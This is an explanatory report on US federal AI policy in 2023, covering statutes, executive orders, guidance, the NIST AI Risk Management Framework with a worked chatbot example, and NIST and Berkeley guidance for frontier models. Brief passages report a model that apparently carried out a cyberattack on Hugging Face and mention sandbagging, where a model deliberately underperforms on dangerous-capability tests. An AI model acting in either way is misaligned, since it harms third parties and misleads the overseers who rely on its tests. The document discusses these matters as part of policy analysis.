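# US federal AI policy in 2023: the NIST framework, the first debates on frontier AI safety, and how much became binding

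## How US federal AI policy is made, and what makes it binding

US federal AI policy is the body of laws, orders, guidance and agreements that the national government uses to deal with artificial intelligence. It grew quickly in 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing the risks of AI, senators held hearings on the most capable models, the White House collected promises from the companies that build them, and in October President Biden signed a long executive order. Congress passed no general law on AI that year. It still had not by June 2025, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office.

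These measures differ greatly in legal weight, and their titles don't reliably indicate it. A measure is binding when it creates a legal duty whose breach has a legal consequence for the party that owes it. Much of what the federal government produced on AI in 2023 created no such duty for any company, because of the limits on what each kind of document can do.

### The instruments and their force

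A statute is an act of Congress. It can impose duties on companies, individuals or the government, and it can provide for fines, lawsuits or prison if those duties are breached. It stays in force until Congress repeals it, it expires under its own terms, or a court finds it unconstitutional. Many statutes, including the main AI statutes in force at the start of 2023, only direct a federal agency to do certain work and impose no duties on private parties.

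Congress often leaves the detail to an agency, which then writes regulations. A valid regulation binds the public as a statute does, provided that Congress gave the agency the power to make it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and typically takes comments for at least 30 days. It then publishes the final text with its answers to the comments, and the regulation generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A White House office reviews significant drafts during the process. Anyone the regulation injures can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. This process is slow, which is one reason governments use other instruments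 when they want to act quickly.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. Courts judge disputed orders by a scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Under this scheme, the president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act defies the will of Congress.

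A president can tell the agencies under him what to do about AI without asking Congress. But he can make a private company test its model or apply for a licence only if a statute already gives him that power or the government has a contract with the company. President George H. W. Bush used contracts this way in 1992, when he ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Such policies can be short-lived. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) recounts that Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Congress can also override an order, but only if it rests on delegated power, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* notes.

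Agency guidance is weaker still. An agency uses it to tell the public how it interprets the law it administers or how it intends to use its discretion. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that studies how agencies work. Its *Guidance Documents* distinguishes regulations made after public comment, which bind the public, from guidance, which does not. An agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly.

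Some critics argue that a company may feel it has to follow an agency's guidance, whatever its legal status, because the agency could investigate the company later. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) reports that complaint, along with empirical research that other scholars cite to show that agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny. Courts consider what a document does, whatever its label. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to review a guidance document on mining permits because it compelled nobody to do anything and state authorities could ignore it. The court did review one on air-pollution monitoring, despite its standard disclaimer, because it required states to change the terms of companies' permits.

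The amount of informal pressure that guidance exerts therefore depends on who wrote it. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the government's main AI framework, as a "non-regulatory" agency. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and has no power to investigate or fine a company that disregards its advice on AI.

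Technical standards are specifications or procedures that engineers agree on, usually in private bodies where companies and government staff work together. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) directs agencies to prefer such standards to ones the government writes for itself. It also advises them on incorporation by reference, which means putting a standard into a regulation by naming it there. Companies under the regulation must then comply with the standard because the regulation requires it. A statute can also make a government standard binding. For example, federal agencies must follow certain NIST standards for computer security, and NIST explains that the governing act does not let agency heads waive them.

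The last of these is the company pledge, a public promise about how a firm will behave. The Congressional Research Service lists securing such promises as one of the three main parts of the US effort to regulate AI, along with using existing powers and studying whether agencies need new ones. The government cannot enforce a pledge made outside a contract, and the company can drop it. Consumer-protection law may apply if the company misleads its customers about what it has promised, but the duty then comes from that law rather than from the pledge.

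### How a bill becomes a statute

Only Congress can create new duties for companies from scratch. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill usually proceeds. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces it, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee's chair decides whether to take it up, and most bills go no further. If the chair does take it up, the committee may hold a hearing, at which invited witnesses speak and answer questions, but a hearing creates no law and commits nobody to a vote. The more important step is the "markup", a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A subcommittee held the best-known AI hearing of 2023, and only a full committee can send a bill to the full chamber.

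In the House, a simple majority can then pass the bill, or two-thirds can pass it under a faster procedure that doesn't allow floor amendments. In the Senate, a simple majority can't end debate on most questions, so a bill's supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to force a final vote. In 2023 the Democrats and their allies held 51 Senate seats and the Republicans controlled the House, so no AI bill could pass without support from both parties. Both chambers must also agree on identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

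A bill that has not finished this process by the end of the two-year Congress dies, and its sponsors must start again. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted at least 75 bills in the Congress of 2021–22 that dealt with AI or had provisions on it; six became law. In the next Congress, which opened on 3 January 2023, she had counted at least 40 by June, none of them enacted. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 was among the bills that died when the Congress changed. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, require certain companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems.

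### Four questions to ask of any measure

Whom does it bind? Under what legal authority? What follows a breach? And when does the duty start, and who can undo it?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is a statute backed by fines, and its terms are definite and easy to look up. It binds companies that run websites or online services aimed at children under 13, as well as those that knowingly collect such children's data. They must get a parent's consent before they collect a child's personal information. This duty comes from the act itself and from a regulation that the act required the FTC to write. The government can sue companies that disobey for civil penalties, which in 2023 could reach about $50,000 for each violation. The duty began when the regulation took effect in April 2000, eighteen months after the act became law. The FTC can revise its regulation after a new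 round of public comment, but abolishing the underlying duty takes another act of Congress.

President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, on American leadership in AI, instructed only federal agencies, and its authority came from the president's control of the executive branch. In response, the White House Office of Management and Budget sent agencies a memorandum in November 2020 that set out ten principles for overseeing AI outside government and required each agency to submit a plan for following them. Agencies that did not comply apparently faced no consequences. Harris found in August 2023 that few agencies seemed to have published a comprehensive response.

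Executive orders normally end with a nearly standard clause saying that they create no right a private party can enforce against the government in court. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* page reprints under the federal AI statute, ends with one. An order still binds agency heads, who must obey the president and may lose their jobs if they refuse. But it imposes no duties on a software company, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office.

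### Frontier models and the change of agenda

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change with each new generation. Their generality troubles regulators because American law has mostly dealt with new technology sector by sector, with one agency for medical devices and others for cars or banks. A model that can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry has no obvious agency in charge of it.

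Few members of Congress had reason to think about this before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use through a web page. ChatGPT was new in that the public could try it. Harris traces the underlying technique to the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and to steady improvement in OpenAI's models after 2019. By early January 2023, New York City's schools had blocked ChatGPT on their networks over worries that pupils would have it write their essays.

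After OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, discussion shifted from cheating to danger. OpenAI reported that the model scored near the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and described how outside experts had probed it for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The Senate had heard similar concerns before the release, on 8 March, when Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, warned a committee that the country was unprepared for AI's use in designing cyber and biological weapons. Nobody could yet say how near such uses were. Harris notes the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model already has but that researchers have not found or thought to test for.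 This uncertainty made it hard either to dismiss the warnings or to write a rule based on them.

### The position on 1 January 2023

The federal government already had an AI statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as one division of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Harris calls the Act arguably the most expansive federal law on AI. It set up a White House office and a committee of agencies to coordinate federal work on AI, created an advisory committee of outside experts, and directed the National Science Foundation to support a network of research institutes. It also defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. Later measures, including Executive Order 14179,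 used that definition.

The provision of the act that mattered most for what followed gave NIST two years to work with industry and others on a risk management framework for trustworthy AI. Congress wrote the word "voluntary" into the text. Under the four questions, the party with a duty was NIST, which had to write the framework. Companies did not have to use it. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline. The statute set no penalty for lateness, though courts can order an agency to perform an act that it has unlawfully withheld. The statute remains in the US Code.

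The other landmark was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on 4 October 2022. It set out five principles for automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services:

- Systems should be safe and effective, with testing before release and monitoring afterwards.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
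- People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use their data.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being who can put an error right.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came with a longer companion text that gave examples from hiring, lending, health care and policing, along with suggestions for designers. Unlike the constitutional Bill of Rights, which courts enforce, the Blueprint was not binding. A notice at the front stated this, and added that the document was not US government policy and did not require anyone, including federal agencies, to comply. It rested on no delegated power, a breach had no consequence, and the White House could withdraw it at will. It could have an effect only through agencies that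 had their own powers and chose to adopt its principles. It also appeared eight weeks before ChatGPT and dealt with systems that sort and score people, so it offered little on the dangers of frontier models. The Blueprint came off the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025, and the National Archives keeps a copy.

### Timeline of 2023

- 3 January: the 118th Congress opens.
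- 26 January: NIST publishes version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework.
- 8 March: the Senate homeland security committee holds a hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 25 April: four federal enforcement agencies issue a joint statement on automated systems.
- 4 May: Vice President Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House.
- 16 May: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
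- 21 June: Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer presents his SAFE Innovation framework.
- 21 July: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 25 July: the Judiciary subcommittee holds a further hearing on AI regulation.
- 8 September: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announce a framework for an AI law.
- 12 September: eight more companies join the voluntary commitments.
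- 13 September: the Senate holds its first AI Insight Forum.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November: the administration announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 6 December: the Senate holds its last two AI Insight Forums.

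## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has 42 numbered pages. Part 1 explains what NIST means by risk and trustworthy AI, and Part 2 describes how an organisation can manage its AI risks. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size, in any industry, that design, build, deploy or use AI, so it is mostly general. Each organisation has to work out the specifics, including how much risk to accept.

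### How NIST wrote it

NIST began work on the framework in late July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice inviting anyone to answer an agency's questions, and later extended the deadline to 15 September. *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists a first workshop on 19–21 October, a concept paper on 13 December and a first draft on 17 March 2022. NIST finished the framework in early 2023, as it had said it hoped to do when it announced the concept paper.

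NIST scheduled a second workshop for the end of March 2022 and took comments on the first draft until 29 April. It released the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 18 August. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, the agency clarified the results it wanted organisations to achieve, added a section on the intended audience and explained how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. Comments on that draft closed on 29 September, with a third workshop still to come, according to Wiley Connect's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organisations.

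This procedure resembled the process for making a regulation, though the result was voluntary guidance. The open drafting probably helped the framework's reputation among the companies that took part. On the day of release, NIST published statements from organisations that had already committed to use or promote it.

### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, whether good or bad. NIST adapted this definition from ISO 31000, an international standard. For harm, NIST describes risk as a function of the harm's size and likelihood but doesn't specify the function.

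A common way to combine an error's probability with the size of its harm is to multiply them. An error that costs a customer $20 and happens once in 100 conversations then has an expected loss of 20 cents per conversation, and so does an error that costs $20,000 and happens once in 100,000 conversations. Many people would worry more about the $20,000 error because it could ruin somebody, and a company can give it extra weight and still follow NIST's definition.

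Either quantity is often hard to measure. NIST notes that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may not hold in real use, and that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison. It also warns that being unable to measure a system's risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

NIST explains in an appendix why it thought AI needed its own framework, separate from its guidance on cybersecurity and privacy. Training data may not represent the setting where a system is used, and it can become outdated. Changes during training can fundamentally alter a system's behaviour. It is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and standards for testing AI software lag behind those for conventional software. NIST also thought earlier guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias or address the risks of generative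 AI, which produces text or images.

NIST then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- **Valid and reliable.** Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of a specific use, and it keeps performing without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- **Safe.** Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
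- **Secure and resilient.** Its protections keep out unauthorised users, and it can withstand unexpected events or degrade gracefully.
- **Accountable and transparent.** People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which makes it possible to hold someone responsible for them.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can find out how the system works and what its output means for the purpose at hand.
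- **Privacy-enhanced.** Its designers protect people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The organisation looks for bias that comes from institutions and society, from data and algorithms, and from human judgement.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy, however private or secure it is. The framework sets no numerical threshold for any characteristic, so people have to choose both how to measure it and what threshold to require.

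The characteristics can also conflict, and NIST gives several examples. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, so a lender might have to choose between predicting defaults well and explaining rejections to applicants. Protecting privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, which can in turn affect decisions about fairness. Even within fairness, a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

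NIST does not rank the characteristics. It writes that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but that the right way to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and that an organisation should do so openly and be able to justify the result. That is reasonable, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to choose a model on a deadline. NIST listed guidance on these trade-offs among the priorities in its Roadmap, a list of unfinished work issued with the framework.

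### The four functions

The central part of the framework, the Core, divides risk management into four functions, which it splits into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories.

| Function | Work it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Govern | Setting policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Working out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
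| Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding how to respond to the risks, and doing so | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Each subcategory describes a result and leaves the method open. For example, an organisation meets Govern 1.6 by having a way to inventory its AI systems. A small firm might use a spreadsheet, and a bank might buy specialised software. Govern 1.7 covers the safe retirement of old systems, and Govern 4.3 covers practices for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information. NIST regards the Govern function as continuous because the other three functions depend on the policies and people it puts in place.

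The Map function applies to a particular system and the setting where it will be used. Staff document the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output (Map 2.2). They also set out how operators will become competent to run it (Map 3.4). The purpose is to find risks that examining the software alone would not reveal. For instance, a tool that ranks job applicants raises different problems in a firm where a manager reads every application than in one where nobody looks below the top ten.

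Measure is the longest function, and 13 of its 22 subcategories are in one category, which covers evaluating systems for the trustworthy characteristics. Measure 2.11 deals with fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12 with the environmental impact of training and running models. Measure 3.3 calls for processes that let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes. The organisation should also check whether its tests are effective (Measure 2.13), since NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify measurements.

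Under Manage, the organisation prioritises its documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (Manage 1.2). It follows a procedure for responding to unforeseen risks (Manage 2.3) and tells the people affected about incidents and errors (Manage 4.3).

NIST states that these actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. It wrote the framework for a wide range of users. A hospital and a video-streaming company face different risks, and a firm of ten people cannot do everything a multinational can, so each organisation may apply all of the subcategories or choose among them. Once a governance structure exists, organisations can perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to go from Govern to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and to return to earlier work as the system or its setting changes.

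NIST sets no minimum number of subcategories to apply, so outsiders learn little from a company's statement that it "uses the AI RMF." To learn more, a customer would have to ask which subcategories the company applied, to which systems, and with what results.

NIST issued a Playbook on the same day as the framework, with suggested actions for each subcategory. The Playbook is also voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

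The framework also describes profiles, which adapt the general functions to one sector, use or type of system. An organisation can write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it wants to, then plan how to close the gap. NIST does not prescribe a template for either.

### A chatbot built on another firm's model

Suppose a travel company wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bookings, refunds and foreign countries' entry rules. The chatbot will run on a large language model that the company rents from an AI developer. This example uses NIST's actual subcategories, but the company and its figures are imaginary.

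Work under Govern begins before the project starts. The company's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), and the company has a process for deciding how much risk management each project needs (Govern 1.3). It also has a policy on risks from suppliers (Govern 6.1) and a plan for what to do if a supplier's high-risk system fails (Govern 6.2). NIST lets the company decide whether the rented model counts as high-risk, which executive signs off on the release, and how long the review takes.

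Under Map, staff write down the chatbot's purpose, its likely users and the laws that apply to it (Map 1.1). They limit its scope to trips the company sells (Map 3.3) and record how much risk the company will tolerate (Map 1.5). Then they estimate the likelihood and size of each possible harm (Map 5.1). The worst case they consider plausible is that the chatbot wrongly tells a customer she does not need a visa, and she loses her holiday when the airline refuses to let her board.

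This work is harder with a rented model. Staff should identify the risks and controls for each component, including those from other firms (Map 4.1 and 4.2), but this company did not train the model and may know little about how the developer tested it. NIST warns that a developer may not disclose its methods for measuring risk, that those methods may not match the deployer's, and that the two firms may tolerate different amounts of risk. It says that both should manage the risks in what they develop or deploy, but does not divide the work between them.

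By the end of Map, NIST expects the company to know enough to make an initial go or no-go decision. The company could stop here if, for instance, it concluded that a plain web page listing the entry rules would serve customers as well as a chatbot. In this example, it continues.

Next, under Measure, staff decide how to measure the risks, starting with the most serious, and record any risks they can't measure (Measure 1.1). They test the chatbot in conditions close to those of the live website (Measure 2.3), and someone other than its front-line developers takes part in the assessment (Measure 1.3). The chatbot answers 2,000 customer questions and gets 30 wrong. Six of those errors could make a customer miss the trip. Human employees who answer the same 2,000 questions make four errors that serious.

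At 10,000 questions a week, these rates imply about 30 serious errors from the chatbot and 20 from the employees. With counts this small, the difference could easily be chance, so a careful company would test more questions. But NIST does not say how many questions are enough, what counts as a serious error, or whether to compare the chatbot with the employees or with a standard of no serious errors. Under Measure 2.6, the company has to show that the remaining risk does not exceed the tolerance it chose for itself under Map.

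The release decision falls under Manage 1.1. NIST lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it (Manage 1.3). The travel company could mitigate the visa problem by having the chatbot pass all visa questions to an employee. It could transfer some of the cost by buying insurance. It could avoid the risk by cancelling the project, or accept it and release the chatbot as it is. If the company goes ahead, it documents the risk that remains for users (Manage 1.4) and decides who can switch the chatbot off (Manage 2.4). It also keeps monitoring the rented model (Manage 3.2), because the developer might change it.

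Suppose the company will tolerate 50 serious errors a week because it plans to compensate the customers affected, so it releases the chatbot. A competitor with the same chatbot, number of customers and test results will tolerate only five, so it cancels the release. Both companies have followed the framework faithfully, and NIST gives no basis for calling either decision wrong.

### Risk tolerance

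The NIST framework deliberately "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Yet an organisation's tolerance determines how much risk management a project needs (Govern 1.3), how far staff need to consult outside experts and affected communities (Measure 1.3), and whether a system counts as safe enough to deploy (Measure 2.6). A company that sets its tolerance high can therefore do less review, consult fewer people and pass its own safety test more easily.

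NIST justifies the choice by arguing that acceptable risk depends heavily on context. An error rate that hardly matters when recommending films could be disastrous when setting drug doses. Laws and social norms, which change over time, also affect how much risk people will accept. NIST tells organisations to follow any limits that already exist in their sector or profession, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exist.

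The organisation that sets the risk tolerance often isn't the one that suffers the harm. When the travel company accepts 50 errors a week, it is partly accepting risk on behalf of customers, who miss their flights and had no say in the decision. NIST recognises that the risk left after precautions falls directly on users and affected communities, and it encourages organisations to consult them. But the company decides how much consultation its own tolerance requires, so this safeguard is weakest at the least cautious companies.

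The framework comes closest to setting a fixed limit in its passage on unacceptable risk. NIST says that development and deployment should cease safely if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. A company whose chatbot was already causing severe injuries could not keep operating it on the grounds of a high risk tolerance and still claim to follow the framework. But the organisation itself judges whether a risk is catastrophic and when it has the risk under control.

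*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the design. It contrasts the design with arrangements that give the final say to the developer of a frontier model, and argues that authority should stay with the organisation that acts. This argument has some merit, because the travel company knows more about its customers than the firm that trained the model, and a developer's single rule for every use would suit many of them badly. But it only supports letting the deployer decide instead of the developer. It does not explain why customers, or a public authority on their behalf, should have no say in the outer limit.

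NIST's appeal to context has a similar gap. Differences in context are a reason not to set one error rate for all of AI, but they don't prevent separate limits for particular uses, such as advice about medicines. NIST could have suggested some, even without the power to enforce them. It left that task to regulators and professions, so the framework is most demanding where somebody else has already set a limit. For a new product with no such limit, the only standard is that the risk tolerance be "reasonable", and NIST's Roadmap listed guidance on how to develop reasonable tolerances as still to be written. NIST also conceded in the framework that risk management might not yet be readily applicable in some contexts while the difficulty of specifying tolerances remained unresolved.

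The process can still improve a decision. An executive who has to write down "50 serious errors a week" may find that harder to defend than a vague assurance that the chatbot is safe, and colleagues can challenge the estimate. But NIST does not require the company to publish the number, so customers may never see it.

### Evidence on whether it works

Because the framework was new, NIST published it without evidence that it reduced harm. NIST left evaluating its effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems, for later work with outside experts and users. In the meantime, it encouraged organisations to check for themselves whether the framework had helped. The framework lists expected benefits, such as clearer go or no-go decisions and better information sharing. The Roadmap listed methods for measuring effectiveness and case studies of organisations'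 experience as two more future tasks.

NIST also acknowledged that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives or accountability within an organisation. It said senior managers had to commit to the work, and some organisations or industries might have to change their culture.

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested something close to that warning. They built on earlier research suggesting that many organisations know of the framework but do not meaningfully adopt it. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a lender: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. Each simulated employee received the framework and had to apply it to one of three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. The AI system was either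 a conventional model that scores loan applicants or a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications. Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model scored.

All 120 responses showed an understanding of the assigned role and turned the framework into suitable tasks, but fewer than half led to anything useful for the whole organisation, such as a decision or a correction by someone with the power to make it. All 30 of the top executive's responses did, compared with 18 of the line executive's, six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the pattern to authority. The people closest to a system may notice a problem first, but they often cannot stop the system or pay for a repair.

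The scorer found plausible reductions in risk even less often, in 22 of the 120 responses (17 of 60 for the loan-scoring model and five of 60 for the assistant). A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that staff can monitor and adjust, while the assistant's risks depend more on how loan officers use its suggestions and how much they rely on them. The travel company would face a similar difficulty, because the damage from a wrong answer depends partly on whether the customer checks it elsewhere.

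These figures provide little evidence of how often the framework works in practice. The employees were simulated, and Simons and Broniatowski say they did not aim to predict how real ones would behave. Every response also came from a model that had been given the framework, so there was no comparison group to show whether the framework made decisions better or worse. The finding about authority is more persuasive because it fits what NIST had said about the need for commitment from senior leaders. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST's guidance should tie each activity to a decision and to a person with the authority to make it.

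*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) reviewed 30 studies and other documents on employees who bring their own AI tools to work. Only six of the 30 applied, evaluated or compared the AI RMF in any substantial way, or turned it into working procedures; citing it was not enough to count. The count covers a narrow topic and reflects researchers' attention to the framework, so it doesn't show how many companies use it or whether they are safer for it.

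NIST may change the text before anyone settles that question. It had planned a formal review by 2028, but in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is now revising the framework, according to a notice above the web version of its *Executive Summary* (2023). The most obvious candidate for removal is Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it has revised the framework.

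## NIST's work on frontier models, and how its voluntary guidance can gain legal force

The travel company in the earlier example knew what its chatbot was for. A company that trains a frontier model often knows less about how its product will be used, because its customers will each find their own use for it. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of the framework's chapter on risk, notes that organisations developing an AI system often will not know how others may use it. Yet the Map function starts from a purpose, a setting and a set of likely users. A frontier developer can list the uses it expects and the abuses it fears, but the list can't be complete.

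NIST's advice on which systems to prioritise fits frontier models even less well. NIST suggests a higher initial priority for systems that learn from sensitive personal data or directly affect people, and a lower one for systems that deal only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data. This is sensible for software that adjusts the cooling in a warehouse, but it could also give a low priority to an agent that writes and runs code without a person reading the output. In July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides machine-learning tools. NIST did add that systems with no human users can still affect safety, so a careful organisation would reconsider giving such an agent a low priority.

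### When development should cease

For a frontier developer, the strongest passage in the framework is the one on unacceptable risk, under which "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" while catastrophic risks are present. Because the passage covers development, it can apply to a training run months before any customer sees the model. It can also apply before any harm has occurred, since the presence of a catastrophic risk is enough.

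NIST doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as present. If a developer's experts see a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model will enable an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives, and the developer might well stop. A competitor with the same estimate could conclude that no catastrophic risk is present, because the attack almost certainly won't happen. Both readings fit the text. A stricter reading, in which any probability above zero counts, would stop almost all frontier development, since nobody can rule out such an attack.

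Stopping safely is also easier for a developer that runs its model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off. A developer that has published its model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) can't recall the copies, so the advice is useful to it mainly before release.

### What the Berkeley researchers added

In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to get more detail on catastrophic risk into the framework while NIST was still drafting it. NIST had given them some encouragement in its December 2021 concept paper, which mentioned low-probability, high-consequence effects of AI and the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend.

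The researchers revised their paper in February 2023, a month after NIST published the final framework. They credited NIST with prompting organisations to consider harm to society as a whole, but found that it had treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. They had assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write that guidance, so they drafted some themselves. They recommended that developers look for misuses they never intended and rate the size of possible harms on a scale adapted from NIST's guide to assessing security risks. To that scale they added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

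One danger they describe is a correlated failure, in which many products fail together because they depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies build on one model, and each correctly estimates a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one, and the chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero. If every failure would come from a single flaw in the shared model, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. Each company's assessment is the same in both cases. The developer is much better placed to notice the difference, which is a good reason to give developers their own guidance.

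The researchers urged NIST to provide a separate profile on general-purpose AI and left the fullest guidance for that document. A larger Berkeley group published its own profile in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. The updated version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), gives developers a minimum set of steps, which the AI RMF lacks. One step is to revisit the main risk assessments before each major stage or investment. A developer would then decide whether to proceed before paying for a large training run, when stopping is cheapest.

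The Berkeley profile also covers how companies should divide the work, which NIST had left open. It assigns a risk-management task to an organisation that has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. In the travel example, the developer would test the rented model for dangerous abilities, and the travel company would check the answers about visas. The 2025 version has more on protecting model weights and on "sandbagging", when a model performs below its real ability in a test for dangerous capabilities.

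The profile is voluntary, like the framework, and comes from a university that has no authority over developers. It advises developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and cites NIST's passage on ceasing development as an example, but leaves them to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before they stop.

### The working group and the 270-day deadline

NIST began work on its own profile in 2023. On 22 June, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a public working group on generative AI, whose volunteers would advise NIST on applying the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. The group could not make rules. By spring 2024 it had more than 2,500 members.

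President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 required the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to complete a list of tasks within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. Unlike the order's reporting duty for large models, this section required nothing of companies. NIST released several documents and a software tool on the day of the deadline.

| Task under section 4.1 | What NIST produced |
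|---|---|
| A companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | A final profile, July 2024 |
| A companion to its guidance on secure software, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models | A final publication, July 2024 |
| Guidelines for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | A draft on misuse, July 2024, and a second draft, January 2025 |
| Environments for testing AI systems | Dioptra, free software for testing how models withstand attacks, July 2024 |

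The first of these, the generative AI profile, is NIST's adaptation of the AI RMF to systems such as ChatGPT. It describes 12 risks and more than 200 actions that organisations can take against them. The risks include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's term for false output stated with confidence. One action applies the framework's general advice about ceasing by having developers plan in advance how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.

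NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and excluded speculative risks from more advanced systems. This made the document easier to defend, but it omitted some of the risks frontier developers most needed to plan for. The Berkeley profile, by contrast, covers the loss of human understanding and control of an AI system.

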